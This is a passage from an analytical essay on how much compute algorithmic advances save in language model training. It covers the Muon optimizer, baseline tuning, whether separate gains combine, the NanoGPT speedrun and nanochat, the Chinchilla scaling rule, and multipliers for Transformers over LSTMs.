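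Kaiyue Wen, who led that retest, later found a way to keep more of the gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) fixed the overall size of each weight matrix and of each adjustment, so that training mainly changes the direction of the weights. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised Muon's gain from about 10% to between 20 and 30%, and the gain grew with longer training. The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. By the Chinchilla constants, that difference is worth a factor of about 1.8 at that scale, but those constants were fitted to different text, and the team chose the settings for both runs by hand.

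This method is related to the hypersphere design on Helm-Burger's list, which keeps the vectors throughout the model at a fixed length. Its inventors reported reaching the same accuracy in 4 to 20 times fewer steps, with models of up to about a billion parameters. The simpler method's gain of 20 to 30% isn't a retest of the full design, but it makes claims of 4 to 20 times fewer steps look doubtful until someone repeats the result against a carefully tuned baseline.

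The largest comparison of Muon with AdamW is NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), which trained mixture-of-experts models with about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 30 times as much as the largest runs in the 2025 retest. In a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW. With equal batch sizes, it also scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (58.2 against 54.5), and in mathematics (82.5 against 79.7), while the coding scores were equal. In a model with 72 billion parameters, where Muon used batches twice as large as AdamW's, it scored about 4.5 points higher in coding but about 3 points lower in mathematics.

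These scores count against the prediction that Muon would fall behind, though they don't translate into a compute multiplier. The smaller model trained on 3 trillion tokens, or 1,000 for every active parameter, about 50 times the amount in the Chinchilla rule. It also used large batches, and Khona and colleagues found that Muon kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. So Muon's multiplier is probably higher for developers who need very large batches, which let them spread a run over more chips and finish sooner.

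*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, all from leading Chinese developers, among the models trained with Muon. These companies can run their own comparisons and are unlikely to have switched for no benefit. But even a 10% saving would justify switching on an expensive run, so their choice doesn't show whether the multiplier is closer to 1.1 or to 2.

Muon's extra calculations also take time, though how much depends heavily on the code. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained language models of 18 and 34 million parameters on one chip. Muon reached a lower loss with the same number of tokens, but the optimizer took more than half of the training time, and AdamW did better when both had equal time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar problem in image-generation models of up to 15 billion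 parameters. With better code, the slowdown can be small. NVIDIA measured Kimi K2's training speed, not counting Muon's own calculations, at 1,029 trillion operations per second on each chip with Muon and 1,051 trillion with AdamW, a difference of 2%.

### Why reported gains shrink

The best-documented reason that gains shrink in a fair retest is a poorly tuned baseline. Inventors know their own method well and have good reason to keep tuning it, but they often run the old method with settings from an earlier paper. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a proposed change to weight decay in the Muon optimizer. In small models, about 90% of the reported advantage disappeared once the ordinary version was tuned as carefully.

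Settings can also be wrong for reasons that are hard to notice. The original tests of Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed twofold speedup, used a tuned learning rate for AdamW. But the code for those tests didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia in models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

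Another mistake is to compare runs before they finish. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as the rate falls. A method that is ahead halfway through may therefore finish behind. Short runs have a similar problem, because some methods learn quickly at first and then level off.

Selective publication probably adds to the exaggeration. Suppose a team tries 19 useless changes and accepts any result that would occur by chance only 5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. If the team publishes only that success, readers can't know about the other 18 attempts. This effect is hard to measure in practice because most failed experiments stay unpublished.

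Nesov suspected that many of the bad comparisons come from a shortage of research compute. This is plausible, since tuning both methods at several sizes takes far more training runs than a single comparison. If so, the methods with the least reliable evidence aren't necessarily bad, because their inventors may have lacked the compute for a better test.

### Gains that small tests miss

Testing only small models can also lead to the opposite error, rejecting a method that helps only in larger ones. In *Tune the Baseline First*, about 10% of the original advantage remained after tuning in the smallest models, compared with 21% in models with eight times as many active parameters.

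Zhao and colleagues found another example when they moved to 3 billion parameters. The combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU (a close relative of SwiGLU) had scored too near the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters to count as an improvement. At 3 billion it came first, 1.7 percentage points above the baseline. They trained only one model per method at this size, so the exact ranking may be luck. But 1.7 points is about eight times the typical variation between their baseline runs at the smaller size, so the improvement over the baseline is fairly believable.

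Muon's history suggests that the cause of a fading gain can sometimes be fixed. Its advantage shrank as models grew until Moonshot added weight decay, and the later experiments with fixed weight sizes recovered part of the gain that was still missing. Someone who had tested only the first version would have concluded that Muon doesn't scale. Such mistakes are harder to notice than exaggerated claims, because researchers rarely publish methods they dropped after a disappointing small test.

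### The comparison behind Nesov's factor of 5

Nesov's factor of 5 is the gap in *Mamba* between GPT-3's complete recipe and an updated one named Transformer++. Transformer++ adds SwiGLU, RMSNorm (a simpler form of normalisation) and a newer way of encoding word positions. It also removes some unnecessary parameters and uses learning rates five times higher.

The higher learning rates may explain much of the gap, since tuning the learning rate in GPT-3's recipe saved a factor of up to 2 in the 2025 retest. RMSNorm is worth about 11%, according to the same rough method that put SwiGLU at 35%, applied to the losses that Narang and colleagues measured. If these three gains multiply, they make a factor of about 3. The other changes would have to account for the rest, unless the gap on the chart is smaller than Nesov thought.

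A poorly tuned baseline matters less for Nesov's purpose than for judging a new optimizer. If developers in 2020 used learning rates that were too low, then finding better ones saved compute, and that saving belongs in the total. It is still uncertain whether the settings for large models were equally far off, because the chart stops at 1.3 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters.

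## Do separate gains multiply when they are combined?

The estimate of about 3 for Transformer++ comes from multiplying three gains that researchers had measured separately. That assumes each change saves as much alongside the others as it does alone. Experiments on small models have given conflicting results. In one, three changes together saved nearly as much as multiplying their separate gains would predict. In another, four changes together apparently saved less than the best of them did alone. In a public contest to train one small model as fast as possible, 82 successive gains have made training 33 times faster in two years, but the contest doesn't measure FLOP.

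### The arithmetic

Ten independent gains of 1.5x multiply to 1.5^10, or about 58x. Seventeen multiply to about 985x, so modest improvements could in principle combine to nearly Helm-Burger's 1,000x.

But gains multiply fully only if they are independent, which is a hard condition to meet. Suppose training becomes unstable at high learning rates, and two different changes each fix the problem. Either change alone lets the developer raise the learning rate and train with 1.5 times less compute. Adding the other saves nothing more, so the pair saves a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.25. If ten gains of 1.5x consist of five such pairs, the total is 1.5^5, or 7.6, instead of 58.

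Changes can also depend on each other, so that neither helps until both are in place. The direction of the error then depends on how researchers measure the gains. Inventors usually add a change to an existing recipe, while an ablation removes it from the finished new one. Here is the compute that each recipe might need, in arbitrary units:

| How changes A and B relate | Neither | A only | B only | Both | True saving | Prediction from adding each to the old recipe | Prediction from removing each from the new recipe |
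|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 225 | 150 | 150 | 100 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Overlapping | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Dependent | 150 | 150 | 150 | 100 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |

Researchers can avoid the problem by adding the changes one at a time and comparing each recipe with the previous one. These gains multiply to the total by definition, because each one excludes what the earlier changes saved.

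### Removing four changes from a small Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues used ablations. They started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and put back older components one at a time, trying at least three learning rates for each version. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The modern components gave these gains:

| Component | Modern version | Older version | Gain |
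|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | SwiGLU | GeLU, a simpler function | 1.17 |
| Encoding of word positions | Rotary | Sinusoidal, as in the 2017 Transformer | 1.44 |
| Place of normalisation | Before each block | After each block | 1.87 |
| Type of normalisation | RMSNorm | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine | Inverse square root | Under 1.05 |

If the separate gains multiplied, they would give a combined saving of 3.55x. The team then built a "Retro" Transformer with all four older components at once, counting the two normalisation changes as one. The modern recipe saved only 1.33x over it. That is less than the 1.87x from the placement of normalisation alone, so reverting all the components did less harm than reverting just that one.

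Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. In the terms of the first table, the four changes depend on each other. If they overlapped, as the two cures for instability do, removing just one would have done little harm. The experiment is a good reason not to multiply gains from ablations, but a weaker reason to distrust the product of gains that inventors measured by adding a change to an older recipe.

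The same paper contains a more often quoted comparison that starts from an LSTM. There the modern Transformer saved a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7. (An earlier version of the paper had 6.28 and 16.66, and predicted 3.43 instead of 3.55 for the four Transformer changes.) This comparison adds little new evidence, because nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four changes. For the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, the predicted saving is about 6.1 (21.7 divided by 3.55) and the observed saving is 5.9 (7.9 divided by 1.33).

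The 1.33 comes from scaling curves fitted to models of many sizes. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues instead estimate the saving from individual training runs, and the shortfall looks much smaller. By that measure, the modern recipe is 2.7 times as compute-efficient as the Retro Transformer and 5.9 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM. They didn't fit scaling curves for the four changes one at a time, so 2.7 seems fairer to compare with the predicted 3.55. On a logarithmic scale, 2.7 is 78% of the predicted improvement, while 1.33 is only 23%.

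The models were also tiny. A Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3, a perplexity of about 200, with roughly 10^15 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B used nearly 40 billion times as much. The models processed only 128 tokens at a time, so the results may understate the benefit of rotary encoding, which was designed with longer passages in mind.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total saving in small models since the LSTM by multiplying their 7.9 by estimates from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. This gives about 76. The calculation assumes that those three factors are independent of each other and of the architecture, which the ablations didn't test. The same calculation starting from the Retro Transformer gives 13 or 26, depending on whether the combined gain is 1.33 or 2.7.

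The tokenizer factor is doubtful. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes thinks it comes from using a tokenizer built for English on text in many languages, a mistake developers weren't making before. Without this factor, the totals are 8 and 16. Byrnes's own estimate is less than 10, excluding improvements in data. Byrnes allows a factor of at most 1.5 for the tokenizer and the changes in the ablation table, 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, and another 2 for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues didn't cover.

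### Adding three changes to a small model

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite test in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, adding changes to an older recipe. They tested layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range), rotary position encoding, and FlashAttention. They trained reduced versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. The multiplier was 50,000 divided by the number of steps the changed model needed to match the unchanged model's final loss.

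| Model | Layer normalisation | Rotary encoding | FlashAttention | Product | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 million parameters | 1.84 | 1.87 | 1.06 | 3.65 | 3.48 |
| About 110 million parameters | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.80 |

At both sizes, the combined gain is only slightly below the product of the separate gains, which suggests that they overlap a little. The difference between the two rows is larger, with the model about twice as large getting roughly half the benefit.

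The second row is less reliable than the first. Sanderson and colleagues also tested two more efficient forms of attention, and in the larger model both ended with a lower loss than the baseline. By their definition, both changes should therefore have multipliers of at least 1, but the paper gives 0.93 and 0.96. The runs were also short compared with the roughly 600,000 steps the researchers estimate the full-size model would need to converge.

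The baseline also matters when estimating how much compute developers have saved since 2017. Layer normalisation dates from 2016 and was already part of the original Transformer, and FlashAttention doesn't aim to save FLOP. That leaves only rotary encoding, with a gain of 1.87 or 1.35 here and 1.44 in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues.

### The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

Controlled tests like these combine three or four changes. Retraining an old model with all later improvements tests far more changes together, and Karpathy's nanochat is the best-known example.

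OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google TPU v3 processors for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, reported beating GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks after 3.04 hours on eight NVIDIA H100 chips, which cost $73. The cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year.

In the post *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy credits better hardware, software, algorithms and data, without saying how much each contributed. Byrnes suggests a rough split:

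| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
| Systems work, such as faster code for the same operations | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Product | 600 |

Only the first of these factors is based on a measured trend, the growth in computation per dollar. Byrnes offers the other three as an example, chosen to produce the right total. A factor of 20 for the learning algorithm and 2 for data would fit just as well.

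Under a strict definition of training compute, only gains from the learning algorithm and perhaps the data belong in the multiplier. By Byrnes's split, the multiplier is 5 without data and 40 with it. Later, in March 2026, switching nanochat to a different training dataset cut its training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, which suggests that data matters a lot here.

### FlashAttention and hardware utilisation

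The systems work in Byrnes's table saves time and money but not operations. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up the attention step, in which a Transformer computes a score for each pair of tokens that determines how much one influences the other. Ordinary code writes all the scores to the chip's large main memory and then reads them back. On a modern chip, moving those numbers takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention computes the scores in blocks that fit into a small, much faster memory, so it never has to store the full set. The model learns the same thing from the same amount of text in less time.

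In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model (a speedup of 1.27) and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one (1.51). The compute multipliers stayed close to 1. The attention step typically runs 2 to 4 times faster with FlashAttention, but it takes up only part of the training time.

For the same reason, speedups to different parts of a run don't multiply. Suppose attention takes 40% of the time, and FlashAttention makes it three times faster. The run then takes 60% + 13.3%, or about 73%, of its original time, a speedup of 1.36. If another change makes everything else three times faster too, the whole run becomes three times faster rather than nine.

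Gains from faster code are also limited, because a chip can't exceed its peak number of operations per second. In the large runs mentioned earlier, from Megatron-LM to Llama 3.1, hardware utilisation (the share of that peak that a run achieves) stayed between 30 and 46%. A developer at 40% could gain at most a factor of 2.5 from perfect code. Larger clusters make it harder to keep every chip busy, so engineers have to keep improving the code just to stay at 40%.

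A small project can gain far more. Byrnes guesses that systems work could make training about 20 times faster on fixed hardware if the first version of the code is careless enough, and perhaps 3 times faster many months later. Training-time records that start from slow code will therefore include large savings that frontier developers can't repeat, because they were already using about 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019.

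### The NanoGPT speedrun

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use one machine with eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The starting code took 45 minutes in 2024.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the 77 records set by March 2026, when the time stood at 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. A second METR analysis (2026) counted 82 records by April 2026 and put the total speedup at 33 times.

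Each record has to beat the last one, so these gains multiply by construction. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported from elsewhere, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented, which multiply to about 32. The contest adds to the evidence because it has combined so many changes. Since the 19th record, in January 2025, contestants have cut the training time by 57%, a factor of 2.3, through changes that each contributed at most 8% and averaged a little over 1%.

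The work needed for each gain doesn't seem to have grown either. METR estimates that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, and that this stayed level while the training time fell from 3 minutes to about 1.5. The estimate is rough. It is based on interviews with two contestants and an AI model's reading of the code, and it leaves out the research behind ideas that contestants took from papers. METR also doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

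The contest's early pace is a poor guide to the pace of research. The first 18 or so records made training about 14 times faster in eight months, but mostly by catching up with known techniques. One contestant saved time by installing a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library, and another got a 30% speedup by switching to a new PyTorch tool for attention. Since January 2025, training time has fallen by about half each year.

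The records also leave out the ideas that failed. The two contestants said they spent most of their time on such ideas, including about 20 hours around a single record. So the contest shows that people can keep finding improvements that work together, but not that the improvements from a list of promising papers would all work together.

A fixed target also encourages contestants to adjust the length of the run and the learning-rate schedule until the loss ends just below 3.28. Settings that produce a saving here may be useless in any other run. Contestants don't have to show that the faster model does as well on benchmarks, and Zhao and colleagues found that a small difference in loss can come with a large difference in benchmark performance.

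The model is also very small. The contest began with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Improvements from the speedrun can carry over to much larger models, as Muon did after the third record introduced it. But that record is the only one METR classes as a breakthrough, and shallow and moderate changes account for a factor of about 21 out of the 31.

### The 700-fold figure

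*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI could speed up its own development, uses a larger number, a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss. This is probably the estimate by Whitfill, a co-author, that METR reports as 707. The speedrun accounts for a factor of 31, so the remaining factor of about 23 must come from the five years before it began.

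Whitfill's estimate of 700 isn't directly comparable to nanochat's 600, because the 700 is a fall in training time on the same hardware and the 600 is a fall in cost that includes cheaper hardware. Dividing the 600 by Byrnes's factor of 6 for hardware leaves 100, a seventh of Whitfill's estimate. Some of that gap may come from the targets, since one project had to match benchmark scores and the other only had to match a loss.

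Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency in terms of training compute, then use training time as a simple measure of it. The two aren't interchangeable here, because Whitfill's factor of 707 includes FlashAttention and a switch to less precise, faster arithmetic, neither of which reduces the number of operations. According to METR, Whitfill found that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years that compounds to a factor of 27 to 41, which leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for running the operations faster. This remainder is close to Byrnes's guess of 20 for a project that starts with careless code.

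Gundlach's separate analysis of the same history, which METR also cites, finds a 75-fold fall in cost, just over a tenth of Whitfill's figure for time. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach concludes that savings in FLOP closely track savings in time and that other software improvements were fairly minor. Whitfill's numbers imply the opposite for the period since 2019. But the two agree on the savings in FLOP, which Gundlach puts at about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

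That agreement is more useful for the dispute between Helm-Burger and Nesov than either total. A gain of 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, compounded from early 2019 to late 2024, when they debated, gives a factor of about 15 to 21, near the top of Nesov's range. The comparison is loose, because the rate may not have been steady and GPT-2 already had some improvements over the 2017 Transformer, and it applies only to small models. But even the gain over the whole seven years is far below a factor of 1,000.

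### Small gains found by AI agents

If a large total gain has to come from many small ones, finding the small ones takes a lot of patient work. It would take 70 gains of 1% to double efficiency, and about 700 to multiply it by 1,000. AI agents, which can run experiments day and night, have started to do some of this work.

Karpathy gave an agent nanochat's training code in March 2026 and let it experiment for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped. The agent worked on a small 12-layer model and kept a change only if it lowered the loss after a training run of at most five minutes. Each change it kept became part of the baseline for the next attempt, so later changes had to lower that model's loss further.

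The changes also helped a larger model, which was a better test. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that when Karpathy applied them to the 24-layer model, its time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a speedup of 1.12, or about 0.6% for each change. Since the gains carried over, the agent probably hadn't mostly been selecting lucky runs, which is a danger when it tries 700 changes and keeps 20. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, and the time fell to 1.65 hours.

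Agents have found smaller gains in the speedrun itself, where people had already removed most of the waste. METR started six AI models from the 78th record and let each spend up to $10,000 on computing. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. Two older models appeared to make progress, but the gains were noise when METR reran the final versions they produced.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas from the best two. The largest gain from Opus 4.8 came from shortening the schedule and spending a larger share of it on the last stage of training, which uses longer passages. GPT-5.5 rewrote the data preparation, which was slowing the run down. The maintainer rejected other ideas as too closely fitted to the target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of 3.28. He described the agents' work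 as mostly fiddling with settings and thought it would be "less useful for helping out on other models."

Karpathy's result is a counterexample to that last worry, at least for one doubling of depth. But the 24-layer model trains in under two hours on eight chips, so the experiment can't show whether any of the 20 changes would help in a run that takes months on thousands of chips.

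## Why do some gains grow with the size of the training run?

The combination tests all used small models, so they would miss a saving that grows with compute. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers seems to have produced such a saving. In the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues, it rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the loss target became lower. If the trend continues, the saving would pass 1,000-fold for runs of around 10^22 FLOP. The savings from most later changes to the Transformer barely grew with compute, with the Chinchilla rule as the main exception.

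### How a steeper curve widens the gap

Suppose the reducible loss, the part above a scaling law's floor, falls as A × C^(−a) under an old method and as B × C^(−b) under a new one. The two methods reach the same loss when:

A × C_old^(−a) = B × C_new^(−b)

Solving for C_new and dividing C_old by the result gives the compute multiplier:

C_old / C_new = k × C_old^(1 − a/b)

Here k is a constant that combines A, B and b. If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If b is larger than a, the multiplier grows with compute as long as both scaling laws hold.

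In practice, people know how much compute a Transformer used, but not how much an LSTM would need to match it. The same multiplier grows as C_new^(b/a − 1) in terms of the new method's compute. This exponent is larger than 1 − a/b because the new method needs a smaller increase in compute for the same drop in loss.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues provide values for these formulas. Their Transformers had an exponent of 0.094 and a floor of 1.9. The researchers also estimate that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year if training compute grows 4.2-fold a year. Since 4.2^0.34 is about 1.63, b/a − 1 must be about 0.34, which makes the LSTM's exponent about 0.070.

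Now take a loss of 5.3, where the gap is 7.9, and lower the target to 4.4. The reducible loss has to fall from 3.4 to 2.5, or by a factor of 1.36. The Transformer needs 1.36^(1/0.094), or 26 times, as much compute as before. The LSTM needs 1.36^(1/0.070), or 81 times, as much. The gap therefore grows by a factor of 81/26, from 7.9 to about 24. That is a little below the 29 that the team reports, so these rounded exponents are slightly off, but they are close enough to show what happens in larger runs:

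| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Multiplier over the LSTM | Compute the LSTM would need (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 7.9 | 8 × 10^15 |
| 10^18 | 84 | 8 × 10^19 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 2,200 | 3 × 10^25 |

### Comparing LSTMs with old and new Transformers

The experiment behind these numbers compared three designs: an LSTM based on the best recipes from just before the Transformer, the "Retro" Transformer from the combination test, and the modern Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained each design at eight widths on C4, a public collection of web text. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 11.2 million.

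They tried to treat the designs equally. For each one, they searched for the best learning rate at four or more sizes and used the trend to choose the rate for the others. They trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual Chinchilla amount, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. For each design, they then took the lowest loss any of its models reached at each level of compute and fitted a scaling law to those points from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

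The LSTM's curve was clearly flatter than the modern Transformer's. The two Transformers had nearly parallel curves, so the modern recipe's 1.33-fold advantage stayed about the same as the models grew. Replacing AdamW with SGD, an older and simpler optimizer, also increased the compute needed by a roughly constant factor.

The parallel curves are weaker evidence than they look, because the team didn't run separate scaling experiments for SwiGLU, rotary encoding and the other changes. One change could make the curve steeper while another offsets it by making the curve flatter. Some changes may also matter mainly because they keep large runs stable, and that benefit is unlikely to show up in a model with 29 million parameters. Instability can appear suddenly as models grow. Zhao and colleagues found that HybridNorm worked at 1.2 billion parameters but broke down at 3 billion.

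The LSTM's curve may be flatter because an LSTM has to store everything it has read in a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can access each earlier token directly. Kaplan and colleagues trained both designs on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size did, but fell behind on the later ones. The models in the newer experiment read only 128 tokens at a time, which gave the Transformer less room to use this advantage. The gap might have been wider with longer passages.

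Earlier research on whether architecture changes the slope is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models, in which Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs, and a 2022 study of translation models, in which Bansal and colleagues found little difference between Transformers and Transformer-LSTM hybrids. The 2022 study measured how loss falls with more data rather than more compute, so it doesn't directly contradict the new result.

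### From Kaplan's allocation to the Chinchilla rule

A change in how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens can also save more in larger runs. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. Under the Chinchilla rule, both grow as C^0.5.

The two rules lead to very different models after a large increase in compute. Suppose they recommend the same model size and amount of text at some budget, and a developer then gets 1,000 times as much compute. Under Kaplan's rule, the developer would use 155 times as many parameters and only 6.5 times as much text, while under the Chinchilla rule they would use 32 times as much of each. A developer who follows Kaplan's rule therefore ends up with a model about five times too large, trained on a fifth of the text it should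 have had.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has separate terms for parameters and data. Kaplan's allocation quickly shrinks the parameter term but leaves the data term large. It then wastes compute because each further increase mostly reduces the parameter term, which is already small.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the point where the rules roughly agree at 10^20 FLOP. Given that crossing point and Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a run of 10^22 FLOP under Kaplan's rule could have reached the same loss with about half the compute, and a run of 10^24 FLOP with about an eighth. Below the crossing point, Kaplan's rule makes models too small rather than too large. The gain from switching therefore shrinks towards a factor of 1 as runs grow towards the crossing point and increases again beyond it, so no single change of exponent can describe it.

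Gundlach and colleagues use the formulas from both original papers to estimate a gain of 3.7 at the compute they use for 2023 and nearly 10 at that for 2025. These figures assume that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Developers who were already using more text than Kaplan recommended gained less.

Kaplan's error had several causes. The analysis used small models and left out their embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can process. These parameters make up a large share of a small model. The learning rate also warmed up over the same number of steps in every run, which put small models at a disadvantage. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that nobody corrected the rule until 2022 because it did little harm until runs became huge, and because finding the mistake required a whole series of expensive runs.

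### Rebuilding the factor of 22,000

With these two changes and a few smaller ones, Gundlach and colleagues try to account for the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues estimated. They do the calculation for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute that a trend line through well-known models gives for 2023:

| Step | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a 2017-style Transformer under Kaplan's rule | 725 | 352 |
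| From Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total | 6,930 | about 3,360 |

The 2.6 is roughly 1.33 from the combination test times 2 for mixture-of-experts designs. Rounding makes the totals differ slightly from the products. The abstract Gundlach and colleagues published for ICML 2026 still has the older total of 6,930.

The first total was too low to explain the 22,000 by a factor of about 3, and the new one is too low by a factor of about 6.5. On a logarithmic scale, the new total still accounts for 81% of the 22,000. On the same scale, the two growing gains make up 88% of the new total, and the LSTM's replacement alone makes up 72%. Better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements, all suggested by the team, could plausibly supply the missing factor.

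Byrnes was puzzled that the first version matched the 22,000 so well, since it left out improvements that must have helped, such as methods that let models read much longer passages. With the lower total, these improvements could account for more of the 22,000. But neither match is strong evidence, because the 22,000 is so uncertain.

The calculated gain also depends heavily on the choice of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Most of the models that Ho and colleagues analysed used less compute than that, so their calculated gains would be smaller. At 10^20 FLOP, the exponents above give the Transformer an advantage over the LSTM of about 400-fold instead of 2,200-fold. The largest real runs used far more than 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, used almost 200 times the 2 × 10^23 FLOP that the paper treats as the frontier for 2025. On the same curves, an LSTM would need tens of thousands of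 times as much compute to match it.

This reconstruction helps to explain how an estimate in the thousands can be right even though most individual improvements are small. It helps much less to explain Helm-Burger's 1,000x, because Helm-Burger counted from the original Transformer, and the factor of 352 comes from inventing it. The table's gains from the 2017-style Transformer onwards multiply to 3.7 × 2.6, or a little under 10. At the 2025 level of compute, where the Chinchilla gain is close to 10, the product is about 25. Nesov also excluded the Chinchilla rule, which leaves only the 2.6. None of these figures includes better training data.

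### Growth that depends on the baseline

If a gain grows with compute, a developer can seem to make algorithmic progress without changing any algorithms. In an example from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, developers switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only build larger Transformers until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as training runs get larger over those seven years, an analysis that uses the LSTM as its baseline will show a tenfold gain from algorithmic progress, or about 39% a year.

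The 63% a year that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for an unchanging mixture-of-experts recipe works the same way. An LSTM would fall further behind with every increase in compute. A dense Transformer's curve has the same slope as the new models', so the multiplier over it stays at 2, a growth rate of zero. Against a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule, the growth rate varies, because the rule's inefficiency rises faster in some ranges of compute than in others.

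The zero is based on the assumption that mixture-of-experts designs save a factor of 2 at every scale, but Forethought cites two studies in which the savings from these designs grow with compute. If those studies are right, the growth measured against a dense Transformer would also be above zero, even without any new invention.

Both baselines are valid. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much compute the world would need today if nobody had invented the Transformer, and that amount grows every year. But it would be a mistake to use the 63% to predict how much better next year's training recipe will be at a given compute budget; a comparison with last year's recipe is more useful.

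Holding compute fixed gives another way to separate invention from scaling. By the first version's numbers, which Forethought discusses, total progress relative to the LSTM up to 2025 was 21,400-fold for models that grew along with the trend. For a run that stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it was only 155-fold, and almost all of that still came from replacing the LSTM. (The paper's text gives 20-fold for a run of 10^18 FLOP, which can't be right if the Transformer alone had already saved a factor of 26 in a smaller run.)

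*Algorithmic progress in language models* found no clear slowdown in progress after the Transformer appeared in 2017. Gains that grow with the size of the training run could explain this. A slowdown would have been natural if the field had used up one of its biggest ideas, but larger training runs could have hidden it by making that idea more valuable each year. A steady supply of new inventions would produce the same pattern in the data, so we can't tell from this finding which explanation is correct.

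### How far the curves can be trusted

The paper's largest estimated gains come from extending curves far beyond its experiments. Ho, who reviewed the paper's first version in a February 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, notes that the Transformer runs stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the LSTM runs below 10^17. The paper draws conclusions about models trained with up to 10^23 FLOP, which Ho describes as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude.

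For the LSTM, the extrapolation is even longer. Matching a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM in the experiment and not far below the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Even the factor of 29 seems to require a short extrapolation, because a Transformer reaches the corresponding loss with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP and the LSTM would need nearly 10^18.

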